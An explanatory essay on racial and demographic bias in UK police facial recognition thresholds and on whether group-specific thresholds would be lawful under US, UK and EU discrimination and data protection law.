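Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, from an earlier stage of the laboratory's work. Wilding and Boffey describe their response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. The council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly, which cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

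In 2024 the police ran 252,798 searches on the database, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. At that rate, returning to the higher threshold would cut the number of searches with a potential match from about 11,800 to about 2,900 a month.

The council acknowledged that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex. It justified the reversal by citing a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit". The underlying argument is that a false candidate does little harm if reviewers reject it, but nobody can review a true match that the system never returns. The police treat the results as intelligence, and their rules require other evidence before they act on a match.

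Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that false matches waste police time. Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, called it deeply troubling that forces kept using a system they knew to be biased. The APCC, which represents the police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, criticised the safeguards and said it was "more by luck than design" that no harm had come to light.

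The fall from 56% to 14% sounds like the loss of three-quarters of the system's value, but it would be so only if potential matches at the two thresholds were equally likely to be right. Let x be the share of searches for people who are in the gallery. Leaving aside searches that return only a stranger although the right person is there, the share that returns a potential match is

x × TPIR + (1 − x) × FPIR

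If the higher threshold had worked as 0.9 did in the test, with a TPIR of 91.9% and no false positives, x would be about 15%. At the old threshold, then, at most 15% of searches could have returned the right person and at least 41% would have returned only strangers, so nearly all the lost leads would have been false.

The loss would be more serious if the images were poor. If the higher threshold found only half of the people who were in the gallery, x could be as high as 28%, and up to half of the potential matches at the old threshold would have been correct. So the police may have lost many real leads, but the two percentages alone are not enough to confirm it.

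The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the database in 2023–24 and obtained 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5%. If anything like 56% of those searches returned a potential match, very few of the matches helped. Scottish officers may search for different reasons or record their results differently, so the figure isn't conclusive for the whole UK. But it suggests that the number of potential matches is a poor measure of effectiveness. The council would have had a stronger case if it had counted how many confirmed identifications were lost at the higher threshold.

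A smaller increase in the threshold might have been a better compromise. In the test, raising it from 0.8 to 0.85 removed nearly 90% of false positives for Black women and lowered the overall TPIR by only 1.6 percentage points.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. The Home Office has said that when a person is in the gallery, the system finds them in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. That rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's results. At 0.75, the FPIR was 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but that claim is hard to assess without knowing the threshold.

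The public did not hear about any of this for more than a year. According to a government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published an updated version that December. The data protection regulator had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called that disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

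### The inspectorate's report of November 2026

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anybody. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

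The inspectorate published its findings on police forces and the National Crime Agency a year later. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises them in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The inspectors found that in some cases officers had relied too heavily on a potential match without making enough other checks, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

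This weakens the main defence of the lower threshold, which was that officers would catch the extra false matches. Police records were also incomplete, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure of 25,000 for the Police National Database, so the two counts probably cover much the same searches. The 74% rate is higher than both the 14% that followed the threshold rise and the 56% before it. The police may have lowered the threshold further, but a larger gallery, better images or a different way of counting could also explain the increase. When so many searches return possible matches, reviewers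 have to reject most of the strangers themselves.

CaraComp reports that forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Each one exposes someone who should not be in the gallery to false matches. Deleting them would reduce false positives at any threshold without causing the police to miss anyone they are entitled to search for, though the size of the reduction depends on how many photographs were wrongly kept.

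The Home Office planned to start operational tests of the replacement algorithm in early 2026. It is unclear whether the police have begun to use it on the database. The inspectors' finding of bias suggests that Cognitec's algorithm was still running during their inspection. The new algorithm will also need a new threshold, because the two companies use different scales. The Home Office has said only that the laboratory's results will inform that threshold.

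## Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful in the United States

Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, bars US employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *§ 2000e–2*, subsection (l)). It also bars them from adjusting scores on those grounds, so an employer can't avoid the rule by normalising scores by group, which leads to the same decisions as separate thresholds.

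When the police scan a crowd, the Constitution applies instead, and it restricts the use of race almost as tightly. No US court appears to have ruled on a face recognition system with a separate threshold for each race, so lawyers must reason from cases about exams, university admissions and public contracts.

### How Congress came to ban separate cutoffs

Congress enacted the ban in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 in response to race-norming. The US Employment Service had been giving job seekers an aptitude test and ranking each only against people of the same race. According to Gottfredson's critical 1994 account, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a raw score of 300 for many skilled jobs put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

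A committee of the National Academy of Sciences defended such adjustments in 1989 because the test's errors fell more heavily on minority applicants. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* illustrates this with 136 carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 15% | 50% |
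| People who passed the test but did poor work | 13% | 38% |

Good Black workers were more likely to fail the test, but a pass was also a less reliable sign of good work among Black carpenters. Researchers later proved that this conflict between equal error rates and equal reliability is unavoidable. The committee thought the error rates mattered more and recommended that the agency keep adjusting scores in some form.

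Critics objected that the adjustment raised every Black and Hispanic applicant's score, while the test's errors affected low scorers of all races. In 1991 a House committee defeated a bill to ban the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. Later that year Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act with almost no opposition, as Gottfredson recounts.

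The case for separate face recognition thresholds is stronger than the case for race-norming was. If anything, the aptitude test slightly overestimated how well Black workers would do, so raising their scores made the test less accurate. In face recognition, the same raw score is weaker evidence of a match for some groups, and separate thresholds would reduce that difference. But subsection (l) has no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy.

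### Whether an identity check is an employment test

An employer that interviews people by video might compare each applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document. It's unclear whether that is an "employment related" test, because the section doesn't define the term. A court could decide that it is, since the check produces a score and an applicant who scores below the cutoff may not get the job. The employer could reply that Congress was concerned with tests of ability, and that a face check only confirms who the applicant is. That reading fits the history better, but it might not help the employer much, because Title VII also has a general ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex.

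An equal false-match target would be particularly hard to defend here. False matches harm the employer by letting impostors through, while misses harm honest applicants. In the earlier two-group example, where the algorithm was less accurate for group B, giving B a separate threshold raised its miss rate from 1.1% to 3.8%. The employer would be using race to turn away more applicants from the group for which the algorithm was already less accurate.

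Using one threshold for everyone could still lead to a disparate impact claim, which alleges that a uniform rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The federal hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations apply to any selection procedure, so they could cover an identity check even if it isn't a test. As a rule of thumb, agencies look for a group whose pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Face checks will rarely produce a gap that large. Even miss rates of 1.1% and 3.8% mean pass rates of 98.9% and 96.2%, a ratio of 97%. With many thousands of applicants, though, a court might find a smaller gap statistically significant.

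### Race, sex and age under the Constitution

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts how public bodies may classify people. How much they have to prove depends on the trait:

| Trait | Standard of review | What the public body must show |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a narrowly tailored way of serving it |
| Sex | Intermediate scrutiny | An important objective, and a rule substantially related to it |
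| Age | Rational basis | A legitimate aim, and a rational connection to it |

A police force could probably lawfully set thresholds by age. In the UK test of the Cognitec algorithm, people in their twenties had far more false positives than people over 41, and a gap like that is a rational reason to treat the two groups differently.

It is harder to predict how courts would treat thresholds that depend on sex. Hellman (2020) writes in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that it is unclear whether the law permits risk scores that depend on sex. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS, a risk score used on defendants, to use gender because this made the score more accurate, but the defendant had based his challenge on due process, not equal protection.

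The largest gap in NIST's table is between regions of birth, so adjusting thresholds only for age and sex would leave it in place. A threshold based on national origin would face much the same objections as one based on race.

Hellman thinks that separate cutoffs based on race itself would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it. This concession is significant because she defends several other uses of race in algorithms.

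The law has since become stricter. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), such a program must survive strict scrutiny, avoid using race as a stereotype or a negative, and eventually end. The Court also found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too hard to measure. Federal agencies can enforce these limits against institutions that receive federal money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education*, so the limits can apply to some private organisations too.

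### Whether equal error rates could justify using race

A police force would have better arguments than the universities had. It can measure false match rates before and after a change, and it can drop the separate thresholds once a new algorithm eliminates the difference between groups. Sparing innocent people from being stopped or arrested is also a weighty aim. And the force would be correcting a fault in its own system, whereas courts have refused to treat discrimination in society at large as a sufficient reason for using race.

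*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) suggests that cases on government contracts could be used to defend race-aware algorithms. Agencies have set contracts aside for particular groups or given their bids a preference, as Stanford HAI explains, and courts have sometimes allowed this. The preference must be proportionate to the agency's own responsibility for past discrimination, according to FinRegLab's summary of the paper. A police force with good test data could calculate quite precisely how much correction an algorithm needs.

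A police force that defended group-specific thresholds as a remedy for its own past discrimination would struggle to show that it had discriminated. Under the Equal Protection Clause, a public body that adopts a neutral rule discriminates only if it does so because the rule will harm a group, not merely despite that harm. A force that bought an algorithm to find suspects didn't choose it because it confuses Black women with one another. If the force had deliberately discriminated in another way, such as in whom it stopped, thresholds based on the algorithm's error rates wouldn't be proportionate to that wrong.

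The ban on using race as a stereotype or a negative also makes group-specific thresholds harder to defend. Suppose the force raises the threshold only for Black people. White passers-by are no worse off than before, but a white man stopped at a score below the threshold for Black people could still sue. The force would answer that the same score is stronger evidence against him than against a Black man. That is true on average, but it may be false for him if his face is unusually easy to confuse with others.

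Narrow tailoring is probably the biggest obstacle. The government has to show that workable race-neutral alternatives are not enough, and several exist. One is a worst-group ceiling, which protects the worst-affected group as well as a separate threshold does. Based on the UK figures, a ceiling would miss several times as many suspects as separate thresholds would, and a court might find it unworkable for that reason. But a police force could also buy a better algorithm, as the Home Office has done.

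Anderson (2023) points out in *The Constitution and Race-Conscious Gov't Action* that lawmakers can avoid strict scrutiny by choosing race-neutral means, and so can a police force. So even if a court accepted equal error rates as a compelling aim, it would probably strike down thresholds set by race if a fairer algorithm was on the market.

### Changing a system before and after its results are known

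The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% each of Black and Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued and won.

The Court held that the city had acted because of race, however good its intentions. An employer may do that only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Beyond the gap in pass rates, New Haven needed strong evidence either that the exams weren't related to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

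An employer could use NIST's table as evidence that other algorithms have smaller gaps, but that would be a reason to switch algorithms rather than to set cutoffs by race.

A scoring change that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if the employer makes it after the test. New Haven argued that it could have rounded all scores to the nearest whole number, which would have put more Black and Hispanic candidates in contention. The Court said that doing so after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores, would have violated the ban on adjusting scores by race. Employers have more freedom before a test, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

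Scholars disagree about how much freedom this gives developers. Hellman agrees with the legal scholar Pauline Kim that *Ricci* protected identifiable people who had studied for an exam and relied on its results. On their reading, a developer may revise an algorithm for future use after finding a racial gap. Others think the ruling forbids such changes once an employer has started using a model. Hellman and Kim's reading seems stronger, because in 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a discrimination claim by a white public employee in Buffalo, New York, who had missed a promotion after the city adopted a new exam.

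### Using race to interpret the evidence

Hellman also thinks an algorithm may sometimes use race while running. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. An algorithm could then count housing only for white defendants. She argues that this may not be disparate treatment.

A federal appeals court did not apply strict scrutiny when police searched for a Black suspect after a victim described the attacker as Black, because the police were relying on the victim's description and not on a belief about Black people. A trial court allowed the census to ask people their race because collecting information is different from using it to decide how to treat someone. Hellman acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice.

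The comparison with witnesses fits a separate face recognition threshold fairly well, because the threshold is based on how often the algorithm mistakes people in one group for each other, not on a belief about how that group behaves. The comparison with the census doesn't fit, because the threshold directly determines whether the system flags somebody.

Face recognition also exposes a weakness in Hellman's distinction between using race to set cutoffs and using it in other ways. Group normalisation uses race to interpret a score, much as her example uses it to interpret housing. Yet it flags the same people as the separate cutoffs she considers unlawful, so a court could hardly approve one and reject the other without ignoring their effects.

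Ho and Xiang are more doubtful about race-aware algorithms in general. They expect courts to treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", and note that the admissions cases require individual consideration and reject numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Setting a threshold for each race is an explicitly numerical rule. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, Bent (2020) asks whether an employer may use race to counteract a gap that its algorithm would otherwise produce, and finds the law unclear. All of these scholars wrote before *SFFA*, which strengthened the doubters' position.

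### Testing, training and clusters

Using race labels for testing carries the least legal risk, because a police force that compares its algorithm's error rates by race is collecting information, as the census does, and isn't treating anybody differently.

Using ethnic labels in training is probably lawful as well. Linghu and colleagues' method needs the labels only during training, so nobody can point to a decision that would have changed if the system had assigned them to another group. This is also close to the design work that the Court approved of in *Ricci*.

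A worst-group ceiling uses race to choose a single threshold for everyone, so the legal risk comes from the operator's motive. Some Supreme Court opinions suggest that a public body may not adopt a neutral rule to bring about a particular racial result. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, another article by Hellman, argues that this misreads the law, which forbids only an intention to harm a group. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which the school board had adopted partly to increase diversity. That left the lower court's ruling for the school board in place but set no national precedent.

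The law is less clear on clustering methods such as FairCal, which uses no race labels but produces clusters that largely follow racial lines. Courts apply heightened scrutiny when a public body deliberately uses a neutral trait as a stand-in for race. Hellman thinks they would probably allow this if the purpose was to bring groups together and not to harm one, but she notes that Justice Kennedy, whose opinion she relies on, has left the Court.

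The legal outcome would therefore depend largely on why the developer chose the method. A developer that picked clusters because they predict each face's risk of a false match has a good defence, particularly if the system treats two people of the same race differently when their faces carry different risks. A developer that tried many numbers of clusters and kept the one that gave the most equal results across races would have a weaker defence. In hiring, the employer should also have the correction in place before anyone takes the check, given what the Court wrote about rounding scores.

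### The risk of leaving a known gap

A company that does nothing about unequal errors can also face legal action. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over false shoplifting alerts from its face recognition system. Staff had confronted customers and thrown some out, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that they searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The company had used the system mainly in areas where most people weren't white.

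The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair business practices, so it didn't have to prove that Rite Aid meant to discriminate. Besides the five-year ban, the order requires Rite Aid to test any similar system it uses later and to stop using the system if the company can't control the risks. The order doesn't require thresholds set by race, and Rite Aid could comply with better photographs, a stricter threshold for everyone or a different algorithm. The order is a settlement that binds only Rite Aid, and it is uncertain whether the FTC would bring a similar case today.

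The federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. Job applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress wrote that rule into the statute and the order couldn't repeal it. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police forces. Individuals had been unable to sue under those rules since 2001, so the rules were applied mainly through federal enforcement.

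The Equal Protection Clause doesn't prohibit disparate impact either. A police force that knowingly leaves a racial gap in error rates uncorrected therefore faces little risk of liability under federal discrimination law, although people it wrongly arrests can sue on other grounds. If it corrected the gap by setting a different threshold for each race, it would risk a lawsuit that it would probably lose.

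Illinois's biometric privacy law requires private companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data and lets individuals sue, but it sets no limit on error rates. A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, makes employers liable if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect. A Texas law that took effect the same month covers only AI developed or used with intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent. An employer using the same face check in both states could be liable for its uneven results in Illinois but not under the Texas law. If the check counts as a test under Title VII, the employer would have to narrow the gap in Illinois without setting different cutoffs by race or sex.

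## Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British law has no general justification defence for direct race discrimination, whereas a US police force could try to show that a race-specific threshold serves a compelling purpose. The lawfulness of a separate threshold in Britain therefore depends largely on whether it counts as direct discrimination. No UK or EU court appears to have ruled on such a threshold.

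### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 applies in Great Britain to employers, businesses that serve the public and public bodies such as the police. Section 13 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. Section 19 covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage.

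An operator can justify indirect discrimination, or direct discrimination by age, by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It can't justify direct discrimination by race or sex this way, so it needs a specific exception in the Act.

Suppose a police force applies a threshold of 0.9 to Black women and 0.8 to White women, and officers stop a White woman who scored 0.85 against a watchlist photograph. They would not have stopped her if she had been Black. This looks like less favourable treatment because of race, and the force's good intentions would not change that. Setting the threshold by the race of the person on the watchlist would not solve the problem, because section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 also covers treatment based on someone else's race.

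The force's best reply is that the Act compares only people whose circumstances are not materially different, and the two women's circumstances differ because a score of 0.85 is stronger evidence against the White woman than it would be against a Black woman. This argument is risky because of a 2004 House of Lords ruling on British immigration officers at Prague airport, who had questioned Roma travellers more sceptically than others because Roma were much more likely to claim asylum on arrival. The Lords held that this was direct discrimination even if the generalisation was accurate, since each traveller was entitled to be treated as an individual. The White woman could make the same argument if the software often confuses her face with other people's. The force could answer that it is generalising about the software's mistakes, not about how any group behaves. That is a real difference,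 but the force would be the first to test the argument.

In an identity check, the person with a grievance may instead be an honest user from the group with the stricter threshold, because the system is more likely to reject them.

Normalising scores by group uses the same labels and leads to the same decisions as group-specific thresholds, so the law should treat the two alike. Using clusters of similar faces instead of group labels is easier to defend, because British courts treat a neutral criterion as direct discrimination when it corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, and face clusters follow race only roughly. A claimant would probably have to argue indirect discrimination, and the operator could justify the clusters with evidence that they predict false matches.

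Keeping one threshold for everyone also carries legal risk. A person from the worst-affected group could use published test results to bring an indirect discrimination claim, and the police would have to justify the threshold. That would be difficult if a slightly higher one removed most of the false matches with few drawbacks. A US police force that leaves a known gap in error rates faces much less legal risk under discrimination law.

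Border control is a partial exception. The Act lets ministers authorise immigration officials to distinguish between people by nationality or by ethnic or national origin. A passport gate that uses a different threshold for each nationality might therefore be lawful where a shop camera that did the same would not be.

### Whether positive action helps

Section 158 of the Equality Act 2010 permits proportionate steps to help people overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. If Black women get more false alerts than any other group, they have such a disadvantage, and a higher threshold for them reduces it. The section can cover an outright preference for one group. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing charity's policy of letting its homes almost exclusively to Orthodox Jewish families.

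A police force relying on section 158 would have to explain why it couldn't protect Black women without sorting people by race. It could argue against the worst-group ceiling because, on the estimates for the Police National Database, the ceiling would cause far more suspects to be missed than separate thresholds would. Those estimates don't justify rejecting a better algorithm, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that forces can start using the replacement algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027. After that, separate thresholds would be hard to defend except as a temporary measure.

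A different argument comes from European human rights law, which binds UK public bodies. In *Thlimmenos v Greece* (2000), a rule against people with serious convictions had barred a man from becoming an accountant. His crime was refusing, on religious grounds, to wear a military uniform. The European Court of Human Rights found discrimination because Greece had not treated him differently from other offenders. A Black woman could similarly argue that a global threshold ignores a relevant difference.

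In 2026 the High Court limited the *Thlimmenos* principle to people who want an exception to a general rule, and ruled out using it to seek a form of positive discrimination, according to Inner Temple Library's *Thlimmenos and positive discrimination* (2026). A shared threshold is a general rule, so a claim against one might fall within the principle. But a police force could satisfy the claim by raising the threshold for everyone. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that states cannot justify a difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin.

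### What South Wales Police had failed to check

Under the public sector equality duty in section 149, public bodies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The leading judgment on how the duty applies to face recognition is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), in which Ed Bridges challenged the South Wales force's use of live cameras.

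The force began its trial in 2017 with software from the Japanese company NEC. It never tested, or had anyone else test, whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The lower court excused this because there was no evidence that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought that reasoning put "the cart before the horse", since the duty is meant to make public bodies look for information they might otherwise miss.

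A police officer had analysed about a year of alerts and reported no bias. Of 290 alerts, 208 were false. The alerts were false 82% of the time for women and 66% for men. Some of the women's false alerts involved two watchlist faces that resembled many others. White north Europeans accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts. The judges rejected the analysis because nobody knew how many people from each group had walked past without setting off an alert.

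They were right, because a group's false alert rate depends on how many of the passers-by belonged to that group. If 98.5% of 208 false alerts involved white people, about three did not. The false alert rate for people from ethnic minorities would then be roughly a quarter of the rate for white people if they made up 1 in 20 passers-by, but about three times the rate for white people if they made up only 1 in 200.

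The force could not have collected the missing figures on the street because, to protect privacy, it deleted the data of people who did not match. The court said that somebody needed to test the software itself. It understood why NEC would not disclose its training data, but found that this did not excuse the force, because a public body cannot delegate the duty. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory measure error rates by running finished algorithms on labelled photographs, so bias can be assessed without knowing what was in the training data, although an expert for Bridges had said that the force could not do so.

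The court also held that having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it was no defence. It pointed out that people make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that the force could not tell from these checks whether its software was biased.

### A force that knows about the gap

The police force in *Bridges* did not know whether its software's error rates differed between groups. The ruling still suggests what a force that does know must do, because the court described the equality duty as a continuing duty to follow a proper process, not to achieve a particular outcome. A force that learns of a gap must consider it rigorously before choosing a threshold, and again as the evidence changes. It can then decide how much weight to give equality against lost leads. The police chiefs who lowered the database's threshold in 2024 would have to show that they had considered who would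 bear the extra false matches, but not that they had chosen the fairest setting.

The duty does not always require statistics. In February 2026 the Home Secretary defeated a claim that the duty required statistical monitoring of how LGBT+ asylum seekers were housed, as 1COR's *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence* (2026) reports. But it is hard to see how a police force could detect unequal errors in face recognition without counting them.

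A police force can't use the public sector equality duty to justify direct discrimination. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, complying with the duty may involve treating some people more favourably than others, but this doesn't permit anything the Act otherwise prohibits.

### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a Metropolitan Police watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. *Facial recognition fight*, by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that backed his case, reports that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that the police later paid him a settlement. A separate threshold for Black men might well not have prevented the stop, because brothers can look much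 more alike than two strangers from the same group.

Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, challenged the force's policy on live face recognition, arguing that it left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 (*Press Summary*, 2026). The judges found the policy's limits clear enough to satisfy the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly.

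The decision offers little guidance on unequal errors. The claimants raised no issue under the equality duty and did not ask whether the policy was proportionate. The court described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", a remark quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls the neglect of the equality duty a missed opportunity. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, but an appeal on the same grounds would not address unequal errors either.

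The evidence in the High Court case *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) shows how rare true matches are. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, which scanned about 1.7 million faces. Watchlists averaged 15,537 people, and positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, which is about nine per deployment, or one for every 1,400 faces scanned. If the software had wrongly flagged 1 passer-by in 1,000, false alerts would have outnumbered the identifications.

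### The proposals of November 2026 and the regulators

On 4 November 2026 the UK government said it would legislate to require an independent body to test police face recognition for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The government also promised a statutory code of practice for the police and another for businesses, including shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the law will cover other public bodies and that the watchdog will take over the work of existing overseers.

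Compulsory testing would fix the problem that *Bridges* exposed. But the announcement does not specify how large a gap between groups a police force may tolerate or how it should set its threshold. Testing can't settle either question, and a small test may miss a real gap.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans two weeks later. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether a use was effective and acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Webster had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways. National standards could reduce those differences, but only if they cover thresholds, which forces otherwise choose themselves.

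The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) already expects police forces to test facial recognition regularly. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) tells all forces to check for discriminatory results, whether they come from the software's design, its training data or the make-up of the watchlist. The ICO's audits of five forces found that they urgently needed to improve several things, including checks on accuracy and bias (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*).

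Essex Police had stopped using live facial recognition cameras before its audit because it had found possible problems with accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that at one threshold the software found 94% of the Black men it should have found and 86% of the white men. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. If this difference is real, wanted Black men are more likely to be caught than wanted white men. An equal false-match target would not be designed to correct that, because the difference is not in false matches.

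### Using a race label at every decision

Data protection law is a separate obstacle. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, face templates used to identify people and data revealing racial or ethnic origin are both sensitive. The police may process such data only with consent or where it is strictly necessary for law enforcement. People in a crowd can't realistically consent. The British rule reflects Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which also requires strict necessity.

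A police force that tests its software for racial gaps has a good case that race labels are necessary, because it can hardly measure a gap without them. A force that uses separate thresholds needs a label for every comparison, and would have to show that a ceiling, a label-free correction or a better algorithm could not achieve the same result.

For most private operators, Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version prohibit using these kinds of data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which a phone maker could ask for but a shop scanning everyone at the door could not. Another is for uses that serve a substantial public interest laid down in law. The UK has created an exception of this kind for reviewing whether people of different races are treated equally, but it does not cover decisions about a particular person. A company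 could therefore rely on it to audit its thresholds, but not to choose a threshold for a particular customer.

Sex and age are not special categories under these rules, so data about them are easier to use. A threshold based on sex could still be direct discrimination.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places. The exceptions include searches for missing people and for suspects in listed serious crimes. They require a national law and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation. The Act classes other systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk where the law allows them. Its list of high-risk biometric uses excludes one-to-one checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

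The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. Suppliers must also declare the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. The Act does not set a maximum error rate, limit the gap between groups' error rates, or require equal false match rates.

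At least two trained people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. If two reviewers as accurate as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers judged independently, they would both accept about 4% of the hardest false matches but both recognise only 45% of the genuine pairs. Real reviewers would probably both accept more of the false matches, because pairs that fool one person tend to fool another.

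Article 10(5) lets suppliers of high-risk systems use special-category data, such as race, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They may not pass the data to anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Article 10(5) seems to cover finding out what threshold each group would need, but not applying those thresholds. A supplier could argue that choosing a threshold by race is itself a way to correct bias. However, the label is meant to be deleted once the bias is corrected, and a system with separate thresholds needs a label for each new person. The permission is also for suppliers, while the customer usually runs the comparisons. No court has interpreted Article 10(5) on this point.

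Guessing a person's race from their face is a more serious problem, because since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer race. The ban does not cover sorting biometric data for law enforcement, or a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A shop or an employer might claim the second exception for software that guesses race only to pick a threshold, but strict necessity would be hard to show when other corrections don't require guessing race. The ban also doesn't apply to a label taken from an existing record, or to guesses about sex or age.

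Under the Act as adopted, the duties for high-risk biometric systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date that binds an operator depends on the final text of those amendments. The Commission also proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader permission that covers customers as well as suppliers and extends beyond high-risk systems. This would remove one objection to using labels while a system runs, but the proposal keeps the requirement to delete the data once the bias has been corrected.

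### EU equality law

The Race Equality Directive prohibits direct and indirect racial discrimination in work, education, social protection and access to goods and services. As in Britain, the general defence of justification covers only indirect discrimination. The directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for racial disadvantage, so a company defending separate thresholds as positive action would need support from national law.

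The EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover policing. But when police handle biometric data under EU law, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also binds them. The Charter prohibits race discrimination but allows proportionate limits on rights, so a police force could at least argue that equalising error rates justifies a race-specific threshold. A shop could not use that argument under the directive.

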